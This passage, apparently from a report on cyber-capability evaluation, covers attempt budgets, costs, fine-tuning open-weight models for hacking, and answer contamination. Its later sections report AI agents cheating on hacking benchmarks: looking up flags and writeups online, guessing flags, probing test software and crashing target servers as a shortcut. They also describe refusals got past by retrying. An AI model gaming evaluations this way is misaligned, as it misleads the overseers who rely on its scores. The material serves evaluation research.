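An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on more attempts. For independent attempts, pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$, but in practice the chance of success per attempt, $p$, is unknown. The usual method is to make $n$ runs, count the $c$ successes, and ask how often a random selection of $k$ of those runs would contain at least one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

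The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ failed runs divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$ runs. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for five attempts is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. Putting $p = 0.2$ into the earlier formula gives 67%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the estimator is right on average and the simpler calculation is too low on average. The estimator needs at least $k$ runs, so ten runs can't be used to estimate the success rate over 50 attempts without further assumptions.

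Cheap models make large values of $k$ affordable. AISI calculates that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. If V4-Pro had a 2% chance of completing a range in each run (an assumed figure), its chance of doing so at least once in 71 independent runs would be

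$$1 - 0.98^{71} \approx 76\%$$

GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models, benefits far less from repeated attempts because $85 doesn't cover two of its runs. A normal evaluation would also usually miss V4-Pro's assumed 2% success rate per run, because a model with that rate fails ten runs in a row 82% of the time.

The 76% depends on the runs being independent, but runs of one model on one target share the model's blind spots. If the attack needs a technique the model doesn't know, all 71 runs fail at the same step. The table keeps the average chance of success per run at 2% but varies the probability that the range is within the model's ability at all.

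| Chance that the range is within the model's ability | Chance per run if it is | At least one success in 71 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 76% |
| 50% | 4% | 47% |
| 25% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |

In the last row, nearly all the benefit comes from the first dozen or so runs, and later runs add little for their cost. The same thing happens when an evaluator averages over many tasks. If a model has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, its average is 20%, but five attempts per task bring it to 46%, rather than the 67% it would reach with a 20% chance on every task.

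Some failures are close to independent from one attempt to the next. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by repeating the attempt a few times.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. This is easy in a CTF, where the grader checks the flag, but harder in a search for unknown vulnerabilities. Suppose 30% of the failed runs in the example end with a false claim of success. The 71 runs then produce an average of about 1.4 real successes and 21 false claims. Having a person check every claim could easily cost more than the $85 spent on the model.

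McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to learn whether its answers are correct, though not on hacking tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions within a run added 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't. A run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so even the smaller gain depends on someone picking out the correct answer afterwards. On most of the study's benchmarks, the success rate fell when only the first or last answer counted.

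A real target may not allow repeated attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses pass@$k$ only when an attack leaves the target unchanged, as when an attacker works on a copy of a program. When the attacker's actions alter the system, it assumes a single chance and uses pass@1. By that rule, an attacker could use 71 cheap runs to look for a flaw in downloaded software, but not to break into a company's network.

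### One long run or many short ones

When the total token budget is fixed, each attempt must be shorter if there are more of them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a single run of 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time, while at least one of ten runs of 1 million tokens succeeded 72.0% of the time. The short runs had the advantage only when the total budget was near its maximum. With smaller budgets, each short run had too few tokens to make progress.

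Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long run. The study didn't repeat this comparison for hacking, where the best evidence is that "The Last Ones" took at least 30 million tokens to finish. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs would leave 10 million for each, probably too few for any tested model to finish it.

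Allowing many short attempts tends to favour a model that works quickly but unreliably, while allowing one long attempt favours a model that can recover from its mistakes. Pooling results from several models also adds attempts. Lebovic notes that taking the better result of two models doubles the effective token budget.

### Tokens, turns, time or money

Two models can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal ones by another.

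Token limits are the most common choice in the large government tests. A limit on total tokens allows fewer turns than its size suggests, because an agent rereads its history at every turn. If each turn adds $g$ tokens to that history, the model has processed about $gT^2/2$ tokens after $T$ turns. With 1,000 new tokens per turn, a limit of 2.5 million allows about 71 turns and a limit of 50 million allows about 316, so 20 times as many tokens allow only about 4.5 times as many turns. A model that writes twice as much at each turn gets only 50 turns from the smaller budget, so a token limit penalises long reasoning and verbose commands.

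Compaction weakens this effect by shortening the history, but it can also affect models differently. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) used software that applied the model provider's own compaction method if there was one and an ordinary summary otherwise. It compacted the history when the history filled 90% of the model's context window, so models with smaller windows worked from a compacted history sooner.

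Limits on turns favour models that do a lot in each turn. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per run and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145. Most models had found nearly all their solutions within about 50 calls, but V4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800. A limit of 50 turns would have hardly affected GPT-5.5 but greatly reduced V4 Flash's score.

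Under a time limit, a model's results depend partly on how fast its host is. An open-weight model gets fewer turns in 90 minutes on a slow server than on a fast one. Measuring computation directly would avoid this problem. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* does so, comparing ways of improving an agent within a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. But this method works only for open-weight models, because outsiders can't see how much hardware a closed model uses.

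Money is closest to what limits an attacker, but prices change and depend heavily on caching. A host that stores the history it has already processed can charge much less for reading it again. In spring 2026, CAISI listed DeepSeek's prices for V4-Pro as $1.74 per million new input tokens, $0.0145 per million cached ones and $3.48 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100 million input tokens cost $1.45 if all are cached and $174 if none are. AISI's figure of $1.19 for a range run is even lower, so it must reflect later, lower prices as well as almost complete caching. On a host without caching, V4-Pro could cost more per run than Opus, and the 71 runs in the earlier example would fall to less than one. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and cautions that real costs may vary.

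CAISI limits its agents by weighted tokens, a unit that gives some kinds of token more weight than others. It gave V4-Pro and the comparison models the same scaffold and budgets, including 1 million weighted tokens per CTF challenge. Weighting makes sense because a plain total counts cached input and output tokens equally, although V4-Pro's output tokens cost 240 times as much as its cached input. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the ratio is 60. No single set of weights can reflect both price lists, so equal weighted budgets don't mean equal spending. Weighted budgets also can't be compared directly with AISI's limits on total tokens.

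Published results often omit the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 didn't give one.

### What a success costs

AISI and Irregular recommend reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, this is $C/p$. At V4-Pro's assumed 2% chance of success, a completed range would cost about $60 on average, less than a single Opus run. As the budget per attempt rises, the cost per success typically falls at first, because more runs get far enough to succeed. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. Spending is most efficient at the low point, but harder tasks may only become solvable at larger budgets.

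Leaving out failed runs can make a weak model look cheap. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These comparisons are fair for tasks that both models solve reliably, but they exclude every task on which the cheaper model failed. Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones. In *SEC-bench Pro*, they used more tokens in every setup, and GPT-5.5's failed runs used more than twice as many as its successful ones.

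Kassianik and colleagues also counted failures when they ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, in July 2026 and the preceding months. The spending limit for most models was $2.10 per run. The agents had no information about their budget, so the researchers could replay each run to see whether it would have succeeded within $0.80.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
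|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The larger budget halved GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Flash, from 15.4 percentage points to 7.7. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since GPT-5.5 had few challenges left to solve. By the rough conversion to CAISI's ability scale, the lead fell by only a quarter, from about 212 points to 158. V4 Flash led Opus 4.8 at both budgets, but Opus gained more from the extra money and cut that lead from 20.5 percentage points to 12.0. So even within one experiment, the larger budget helped the open-weight model against one closed model and hurt it against another. These differences are uncertain because there were only 39 challenges. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead at the larger budget is 1.7 to 15.4 percentage points.

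At the full budget, V4 Flash cost a quarter more per solved challenge than GPT-5.5 because it took many more steps. The solutions it found after passing $0.80 cost about four and a half times as much each as the earlier ones, counting the money spent on runs that still failed.

Refusals distort measured costs as well as scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 runs and solved only 9.4% of the challenges, yet it had the lowest cost per success of any model, because a refusal costs almost nothing. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%, although other changes to the service may have contributed to the increase.

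DeepSeek V4-Pro had a limit of $0.75 per run and solved 43.9% of tasks, about half as many as V4 Flash solved with a limit of $2.10. Most of the other models could also spend nearly three times as much per run as V4-Pro, so this result doesn't establish that V4-Pro is weaker at hacking. Replaying its runs can't establish this either, because a replay can simulate only a smaller budget.

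## Fine-tuning and other post-training

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets don't change a model's parameters, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change them by training it further. Customers of a closed model can at most use a fine-tuning service, for which the developer chooses the models and sets the rules. A test of an open-weight model as released may therefore understate what a capable user could get out of it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that a rigorous risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify an open-weight model, including fine-tuning. AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight models as released, so their lag estimates don't account for such modifications.

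People fine-tune models to stop them from refusing requests or to make them better at hacking. They can train a model to imitate records of successful work (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reinforce behavior that earns a reward, such as finding a flag (reinforcement learning).

### Small models trained on CTF challenges

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained open-weight models on 9,464 artificial records of CTF attempts. Two language models produced the records from published solutions, one playing the contestant and the other imitating the computer. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only 486 records, all from successful attempts on real, running challenges. Both studies removed training material that overlapped with the test challenges.

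The tests were InterCode-CTF (a set of high-school challenges), NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Each model had one attempt per challenge, and the last column weights all 323 challenges equally.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as released | 60.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo training | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
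| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero training | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as released | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as released | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

Training on CTF-Dojo's 486 records raised Qwen's overall score by 11.6 points and cut its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 16.9 points to 5.3. The gap nearly disappeared on the high-school challenges, but on the university-level NYU challenges the trained model solved about 20 of 192 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 32.

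CTF-Dojo's gain of 11.6 points is measured from a starting score of 20.3%. In the Cyber-Zero study, the same released model solved 22.0% of the challenges, which would make the gain 9.9 points. Cyber-Zero's final score was slightly higher than CTF-Dojo's, but it used 19 times as many records, which were also of a different kind.

A large gain can also reflect a poor starting point. Zhuo and colleagues gave the Cyber-Zero training to two related models with 32 billion parameters. One, from the Qwen2.5 family, rose from 68.1% to 71.4% on InterCode-CTF. The other, SWE-agent-LM, which its developers had specialised for software engineering, rose from 34.1% to the same 71.4%. SWE-agent-LM gained about 11 times as many percentage points, but most of its gain probably came from undoing a mismatch between its earlier training and the new scaffold. A smaller version of SWE-agent-LM went from 0% to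 46.2%, while its Qwen2.5 relative went from 34.1% to 47.3%. The score of zero was therefore a poor guide to what the smaller model could learn to do with modest extra training.

### A stronger model that gained little

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges and reserved the professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test.

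The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but not by more than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on any of the hacking tests. On the ranges, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and had the model choose among several possible next steps, but none of these additions improved results by more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

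OpenAI gave o3 no extra training for this comparison, which makes o3's lead more convincing because all the extra work went into its competitor. But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because a small gain supported its decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI also reports that the fine-tuned model stayed below the "High" cyber risk level in the company's own safety framework.

Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small gain. Training the model not to refuse accounted for much of the improvement in their parallel biology tests, but it could add nothing here because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Web access didn't help much because the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Most failures involved general skills in which OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively, such as managing time, using tools and not giving up too soon.

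Qwen3-32B probably had more to gain because it was weaker in these skills. In Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues describe poor planning and tool use as a main reason why the open models of the time trailed at CTF challenges. If this explanation is right, outsiders can gain less from fine-tuning as developers get better at training models to work as agents. But OpenAI's result doesn't establish an upper limit on those gains, because the training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Different data might have helped more.

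All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current open-weight models are far stronger. One of the few studies of newer models, *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026), reports average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTF challenges after further training of three Qwen models.

### What $36 of computing can buy

An attacker with little money can also improve an agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led by researchers at Princeton University, gave an agent built on the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The agent could use this time to improve itself, without help from people, stronger models or outside information. Before any changes, it solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 turns. The best use of the eight hours raised this rate by more than 40%,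 to at least 81%.

The study compared five types of modification:

| Modification | What the budget allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 33 attempts of 20 turns | about 80% solved within 10 attempts |
| More turns per attempt | 5 attempts of 50 turns | single-attempt success stopped rising at 40 turns |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | 15 rounds | about 81% solved within 10 rounds; the best of the five overall |
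| Training on the agent's own successes | one round of training, then up to 3 attempts | better than the original at every number of attempts tested |
| Revising the scaffold | a few revisions, then up to 3 attempts | higher single-attempt success, but with large swings along the way |

The gain of more than 40% came from rewriting the prompt, not from fine-tuning. Of the five modifications, only training requires control over the parameters. Users of a closed model can also rewrite prompts, repeat attempts, allow more turns and revise the scaffold. It would therefore be wrong to add 40% to an open-weight model's score but not to a closed model's.

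The self-training result is still remarkable, because the agent learned from just 33 successful runs on a separate set of practice tasks. Longer training raised the success rate of single attempts on the practice tasks, but the agent's attempts became more alike, and it solved fewer tasks when it had many attempts.

The value of fine-tuning can depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Suppose a released model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while the fine-tuned version always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the fine-tuned version solves 50% of the tasks and the released model solves 30%. With ten attempts, the released model solves 97%, while the fine-tuned version still solves 50%.

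### The GLM series

Z.ai has released pairs of models that seem to differ only in post-training, which makes them a natural experiment on its effects. SemiAnalysis found that the configuration files of the first pair, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, are identical apart from a software version number, as expected if the two share a base model.

Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.1* reports CyberGym scores of 68.7% for GLM-5.1 and 48.3% for GLM-5, a gain of 20.4 percentage points. But an earlier results table, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5*, lists GLM-5 at 43.2%. CyberGym has about 1,500 tasks, so chance alone would rarely shift a score by five points, and Z.ai probably changed the test setup. Two other models have the same scores in both tables, 17.3% and 41.3%. Z.ai therefore seems to have retested GLM-5 but not these two, which raised GLM-5's score relative to theirs by five points without further training.

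The scaffold could also account for part of the 20.4 points. According to Tabbit, Z.ai ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code 2.1.56, without web tools and with a limit of 250 minutes per task. If GLM-5's score of 48.3% comes from the same setup, the gain is due to post-training. If it comes from an older version of Claude Code or another scaffold, post-training accounts for less of it.

A different scaffold can raise scores about as much as the post-training that separates GLM-5.1 from GLM-5. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in its own multi-agent system and solved 84.0% of the tasks, 15.3 percentage points more than Z.ai did in Claude Code. By the rough conversion to CAISI's ability scale, Tencent's system added 152 points and post-training added 148. Tencent was testing its own product, and its system may have used more computing time. Even so, an evaluator who compared GLM-5 in Claude Code with GLM-5.1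 in Tencent's system would credit post-training with about twice its real effect.

The second pair is GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model and every gain comes from post-training. The card reports results on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, another test of exploit building. The last column uses the rough conversion to CAISI's scale.

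| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83 points |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 227 points |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours per task | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 240 points |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours per task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 229 points |

The gains in exploit building are nearly three times the gain on CyberGym. For comparison, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 142 points on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, so the measured lag can change a lot without a new base model.

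Some of the increase may still come from the setup. The card lists Claude Code as the scaffold for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but doesn't list one for GLM-5.2. However, the similar result from Japan's AI Safety Institute makes it unlikely that the scaffold explains most of the gain. The CyberGym scores of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 aren't directly comparable, because Z.ai removed the time limit for GLM-5.3.

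According to the card, the new hacking ability is emergent and developed faster than Z.ai expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the improvement wasn't just a side effect of better programming. Such training can also change hacking scores independently of other skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking but well below it on CAISI's own software engineering benchmark.

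These results show how much better a model can get on the same base, but not whether an outsider could have turned GLM-5.2 into something like GLM-5.3, since Z.ai has far more data, expertise and computing power than most users.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

Fine-tuning may reveal an ability that the released model already had but rarely used, or it may create one that the model lacked. If it reveals an ability, the original test underestimated the model, and better elicitation might have brought it out without any training. If it creates one, the original score may have been accurate for the released weights, but someone can still fine-tune them into a more dangerous model.

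Repeated attempts by the released model help to show whether fine-tuning added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a fine-tuned model solves a task at the first attempt, and the released model has a 5% chance per attempt. The released model then has a 92% chance of solving the task at least once in 50 independent attempts. A success would show that the ability already existed and that training had made it more reliable. If the released model failed all 50 times, its chance per attempt would probably be below 6%, at least in that scaffold.

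The scaffold matters here because success rates can level off well before a model reaches its limit. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on CTF challenges, simulated break-ins and real vulnerabilities. Increasing the number of attempts from 4 to 16 raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, so the models seemed to have reached their limit. Fan and colleagues then used software that diagnosed each failure and rewrote the scaffold before the next attempt. With at most 16 attempts and unchanged parameters, the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than with 16 ordinary attempts. On NYU CTF Bench, for example, Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 39.6% to 54.7%.

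The models themselves had not changed, so they must already have been able to solve these extra tasks when given the right instructions and feedback. If fine-tuning had produced the same 13.6-point gain, an evaluator who had seen only the 16 ordinary attempts might have concluded that the training had created a new ability.

Sometimes a model can carry out a solution but doesn't find it without a hint. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues gave six models hints from published solutions, with the flags removed. They had found solutions for only 150 of the 658 challenges, but the average number solved rose from 168 to 217. Training that taught the missing ideas would add knowledge, even if the models already had the practical skills they needed.

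The GLM series gives mixed evidence on whether post-training adds abilities or reveals existing ones. GLM-5 found Iozzo's bug in compiled code once it had a better scaffold, so on that task GLM-5.1's extra training probably revealed an ability GLM-5 already had. On ExploitGym, however, GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks with six hours each, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two, so more time alone doesn't close the gap. Running GLM-5.2 many times in several scaffolds would better test whether it already had the ability.

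Researchers can check whether a training method is good at revealing abilities by hiding one on purpose. They train a copy of a model to do badly on hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password, and then a second team tries to restore the ability without the password. Because the researchers know how well the model does with the password, they can calculate how much of the ability the second team recovered:

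$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{after training}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{with password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a password-locked model solves 5% of tasks without the password and 45% with it, and retraining raises its score without the password to 41%, then retraining has recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

A test like this would make OpenAI's result easier to interpret. The small gain could mean that gpt-oss had little ability left to reveal, or that the training was bad at revealing it. If the same training recovered 90% of a deliberately hidden ability, the first explanation would become more likely. But an ability that researchers have recently suppressed may be easier to recover than one the model has never used reliably. The test also can't measure how well a training method creates new abilities, since the model had the hidden ability from the start.

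### Fine-tuned and released models

Comparing a fine-tuned open-weight model with a closed model as released makes sense when the question is what capabilities attackers can get. Attackers can retrain the open-weight model but usually have to use the closed one as it is. In this comparison, Qwen3-32B trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5.3 points after CTF-Dojo training.

The comparison is an unfair measure of how far open-weight models trail in ability, because only one model had extra training. The two models were 16.9 points apart as released, and the gap would be the same if the training had also raised Claude's score by 11.6 points. If Claude had gained as little as gpt-oss did, the gap would be close to 5 points. Only Anthropic could have tested this without restrictions. Even when a fine-tuned open-weight model beats a closed model as released, the closed model might regain the lead with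 the same training.

Refusals raise the same issue, because developers train closed models to refuse some requests and outsiders can't freely undo this training. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some CyberGym tasks when Z.ai compared them with GLM-5.1, and that Z.ai acknowledged this likely affected the two models' scores. These refusals should count in an estimate of what attackers can get from each model, provided attackers can't easily get around them, but not in an estimate of the models' hacking ability.

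## Public solutions and contaminated scores

Training can also raise a model's score by exposing it to the test. After a CTF competition, players often publish step-by-step solutions, called writeups, and many hacking benchmarks reuse those challenges. A writeup can affect a score through the model's training data (training contamination), a web search during the test (solution lookup), or a scaffold that already contains the answer.

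Training contamination probably helps the newer of two models, because more solutions were online when its developer collected the training data. In a lag estimate, the newer model is the open-weight one, which came out months after the closed model it matches, so contamination would make the lag look too short. Solution lookup helps agents that search the web well. In the best-documented cases these agents ran on closed models, so lookup would make the gap look too wide. Answers in a scaffold help whichever model runs in it.

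The net effect therefore depends on which models have had access to the solutions. Suppose that a closed model can solve 60% of a benchmark by its own skill and an open-weight model 40%, and that a model also gets credit for every task whose solution it knows. If it knows the solutions to a random share $c$ of the tasks, a true success rate $s$ becomes

$$s' = s + c(1 - s)$$

The table shows the result when $c$ is 20%.

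| Who knows the solutions | Closed model | Open-weight model | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both | 68% | 52% | 16 points |
| Only the closed model | 68% | 40% | 28 points |
| Only the open-weight model | 60% | 52% | 8 points |

Even equal contamination narrows the gap, because the weaker model has more unsolved tasks on which a known solution can help.

### Looking up answers during the test

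Early agents seem to have made little use of published solutions. In 2024, Shao and colleagues examined 31 runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a web challenge that had five public solutions on GitHub. None of the agents referred to any of them.

Some later models did look up solutions online. CAISI used language models to search its old test transcripts for cheating, and people checked the cases this turned up. On Cybench, GPT-5 had succeeded in three attempts by finding a flag or writeup online, and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a writeup, searched it for the letters that begin the flag, and submitted what it found. CAISI found no such cases among the open-weight models in its logs, which included DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 and Alibaba's QwQ, or among six closed models besides GPT-5 and o3.

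That is only weak evidence that open-weight models look up fewer answers, because CAISI had run some models more often than others. Suppose GPT-5 had five runs on each of the 40 tasks. Its three lookups would then be 1.5% of its runs, and an open-weight model with the same rate and one run per task would have a 55% chance of showing no lookups. The open-weight models in the logs are also old, and newer ones are much better at using tools.

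Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, put successful lookups at 0.3% or more of CAISI's Cybench logs. With four cases, that implies roughly 1,100 to 1,600 runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026) reports an audit with a tool called Meerkat that found 16 cases among 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. The percentages aren't directly comparable because only CAISI's total includes failed runs.

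A rate of 3.4% would have a small effect if it were the same for every model. Removing 3.4% of the successes from a score of 50% leaves 48.3%, a drop of about 12 points on CAISI's ability scale, compared with a gap of about 64 points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on CTF challenges. But if all 16 cases came from one model with 60 successes, removing them would lower that model's score by more than a quarter.

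Lookup can be far more common when the scaffold encourages web searches. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added a search tool to an existing CTF scaffold and ran it with three closed models on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solved challenges across the three models. In the transcripts, agents copied a flag from a public source in 63 cases and used a writeup in eight. Lookup could therefore account for the whole gain, although the agents might have solved some of those challenges anyway.

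Some searches are legitimate, since human players look up techniques too. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent read a general guide to attacking compiled programs, then examined its target program and found the flaw. An evaluator who counted every search as cheating would reject this solution.

CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. For example, 14 models each tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some of its hacking runs. The rate varied between models but showed no clear trend with capability. Besides looking up solutions, AISI's definition of cheating includes attacking systems outside the task and probing the test software for answers.

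These attempts don't show that AISI's scores are inflated. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. An attempt can also lower a score if the agent wastes its budget on it.

Some shortcuts don't need a published solution. On CVE-Bench, where the agent is supposed to exploit a particular flaw, CAISI found models that overloaded the target server until it stopped responding. At least 4.8% of runs succeeded through shortcuts like this, a much higher share than succeeded through lookup on Cybench. The models that CAISI names are all closed. CVE-Bench is one of the four benchmarks behind CAISI's estimate of hacking ability, so any such successes left in the data would make older closed models look stronger than they were.

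### Answers in the scaffold

On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, one leaderboard entry scored 81.8% when its agent had access to leaked answers and about 71.7% without them. By the rough conversion to CAISI's scale, the leaked answers added about 100 points. Terminal-Bench 2 is not a hacking benchmark, so the effect on hacking scores could be larger or smaller. Anyone who compared this entry with another model in a clean scaffold would have wrongly attributed the gain from the leaked answers to a better model or scaffold.

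Scaffolds that retrieve hacking knowledge are harder to judge. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes a scaffold that gives the model examples of vulnerable code and advice on exploiting particular flaws. The scaffold raised the number of InterCode-CTF challenges solved from 39 to 73 out of 100. Gains from a library of general techniques are legitimate elicitation, because an attacker could use the same library against new targets. But if the library contains writeups of the test challenges, much of the gain would disappear on a new target. The paper also reports improvements in real competitions, so at least part of this scaffold's benefit probably carries over to new challenges.

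The test environment can also leak answers, and blocking internet access does not prevent this. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible to them.

### Models trained on writeups

Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, the two fine-tuning studies by Zhuo and colleagues, differed in how they filtered out test material.

For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues left out writeups from every competition that their test benchmarks cover and kept 6,188 from 543 other competitions. This is stricter than removing only the test challenges, because it also excludes other challenges from the same events, which may have the same designers and similar solutions.

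The filter can't remove anything the original Qwen models had already learned. If a model could use a memorised solution before the extra training, the solution raises its scores both before and after, so most of the effect cancels out of the measured gain. The effect doesn't cancel in a comparison between the trained model and Claude, whose training data may contain more or fewer of the same writeups.

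CTF-Dojo's filter seems to have missed some test challenges. Zhuo and colleagues report removing challenges that appear in the test benchmarks, three of them by hand. But their list of the remaining challenges includes 13 from the 2017 CSAW competition and four from its 2021 qualifying round, and NYU CTF Bench draws on the same competition from 2017 to 2023. Eleven of the names, including "bananascript", "grumpcheck" and "Alien Math", also appear in Shao and colleagues' list of test challenges. Ten of these are in the same category in both lists, so a coincidence is unlikely.

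Only six of the eleven could have contributed training records, because the models that produced the records failed to solve the other five. Even if the trained 32-billion-parameter model solved all six because of this exposure, they would account for only 1.9 of the 11.6 points it gained overall. But they could account for about six of the 11 extra challenges it solved on the university-level NYU CTF Bench, which is more than half of its improvement there.

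The other two test benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode-CTF, look less contaminated. CTF-Dojo contains four challenges from the 2022 and 2023 editions of SekaiCTF, which *HackWorld* (2025) lists among Cybench's sources, and 17 from picoCTF, the source of InterCode-CTF. The models that produced the training records solved none of these 21 challenges, so none could have ended up in the training data.

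The experiment in which Zhuo and colleagues gave models writeups without the flags also shows how much knowing the method helps different models. The table gives the share of CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges that each model solved.

| Model | Without writeups | With writeups | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 36.2% | 46.4% | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 33.0% | 39.7% | 6.7 |
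| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (open-weight) | 30.4% | 33.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder (open-weight) | 23.9% | 32.5% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 17.2% | 24.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (open-weight) | 12.9% | 21.1% | 8.2 |

With writeups in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 67 more challenges, a large increase given that only 150 had a writeup. The writeups increased its lead over DeepSeek from 5.8 points to 12.5, but cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Qwen3-Coder from 9.1 points to 7.2. So even when every model has the same writeups, the gap between two models can grow or shrink. A writeup in the prompt is easier to use than one a model saw during training, so memorised writeups probably help less.

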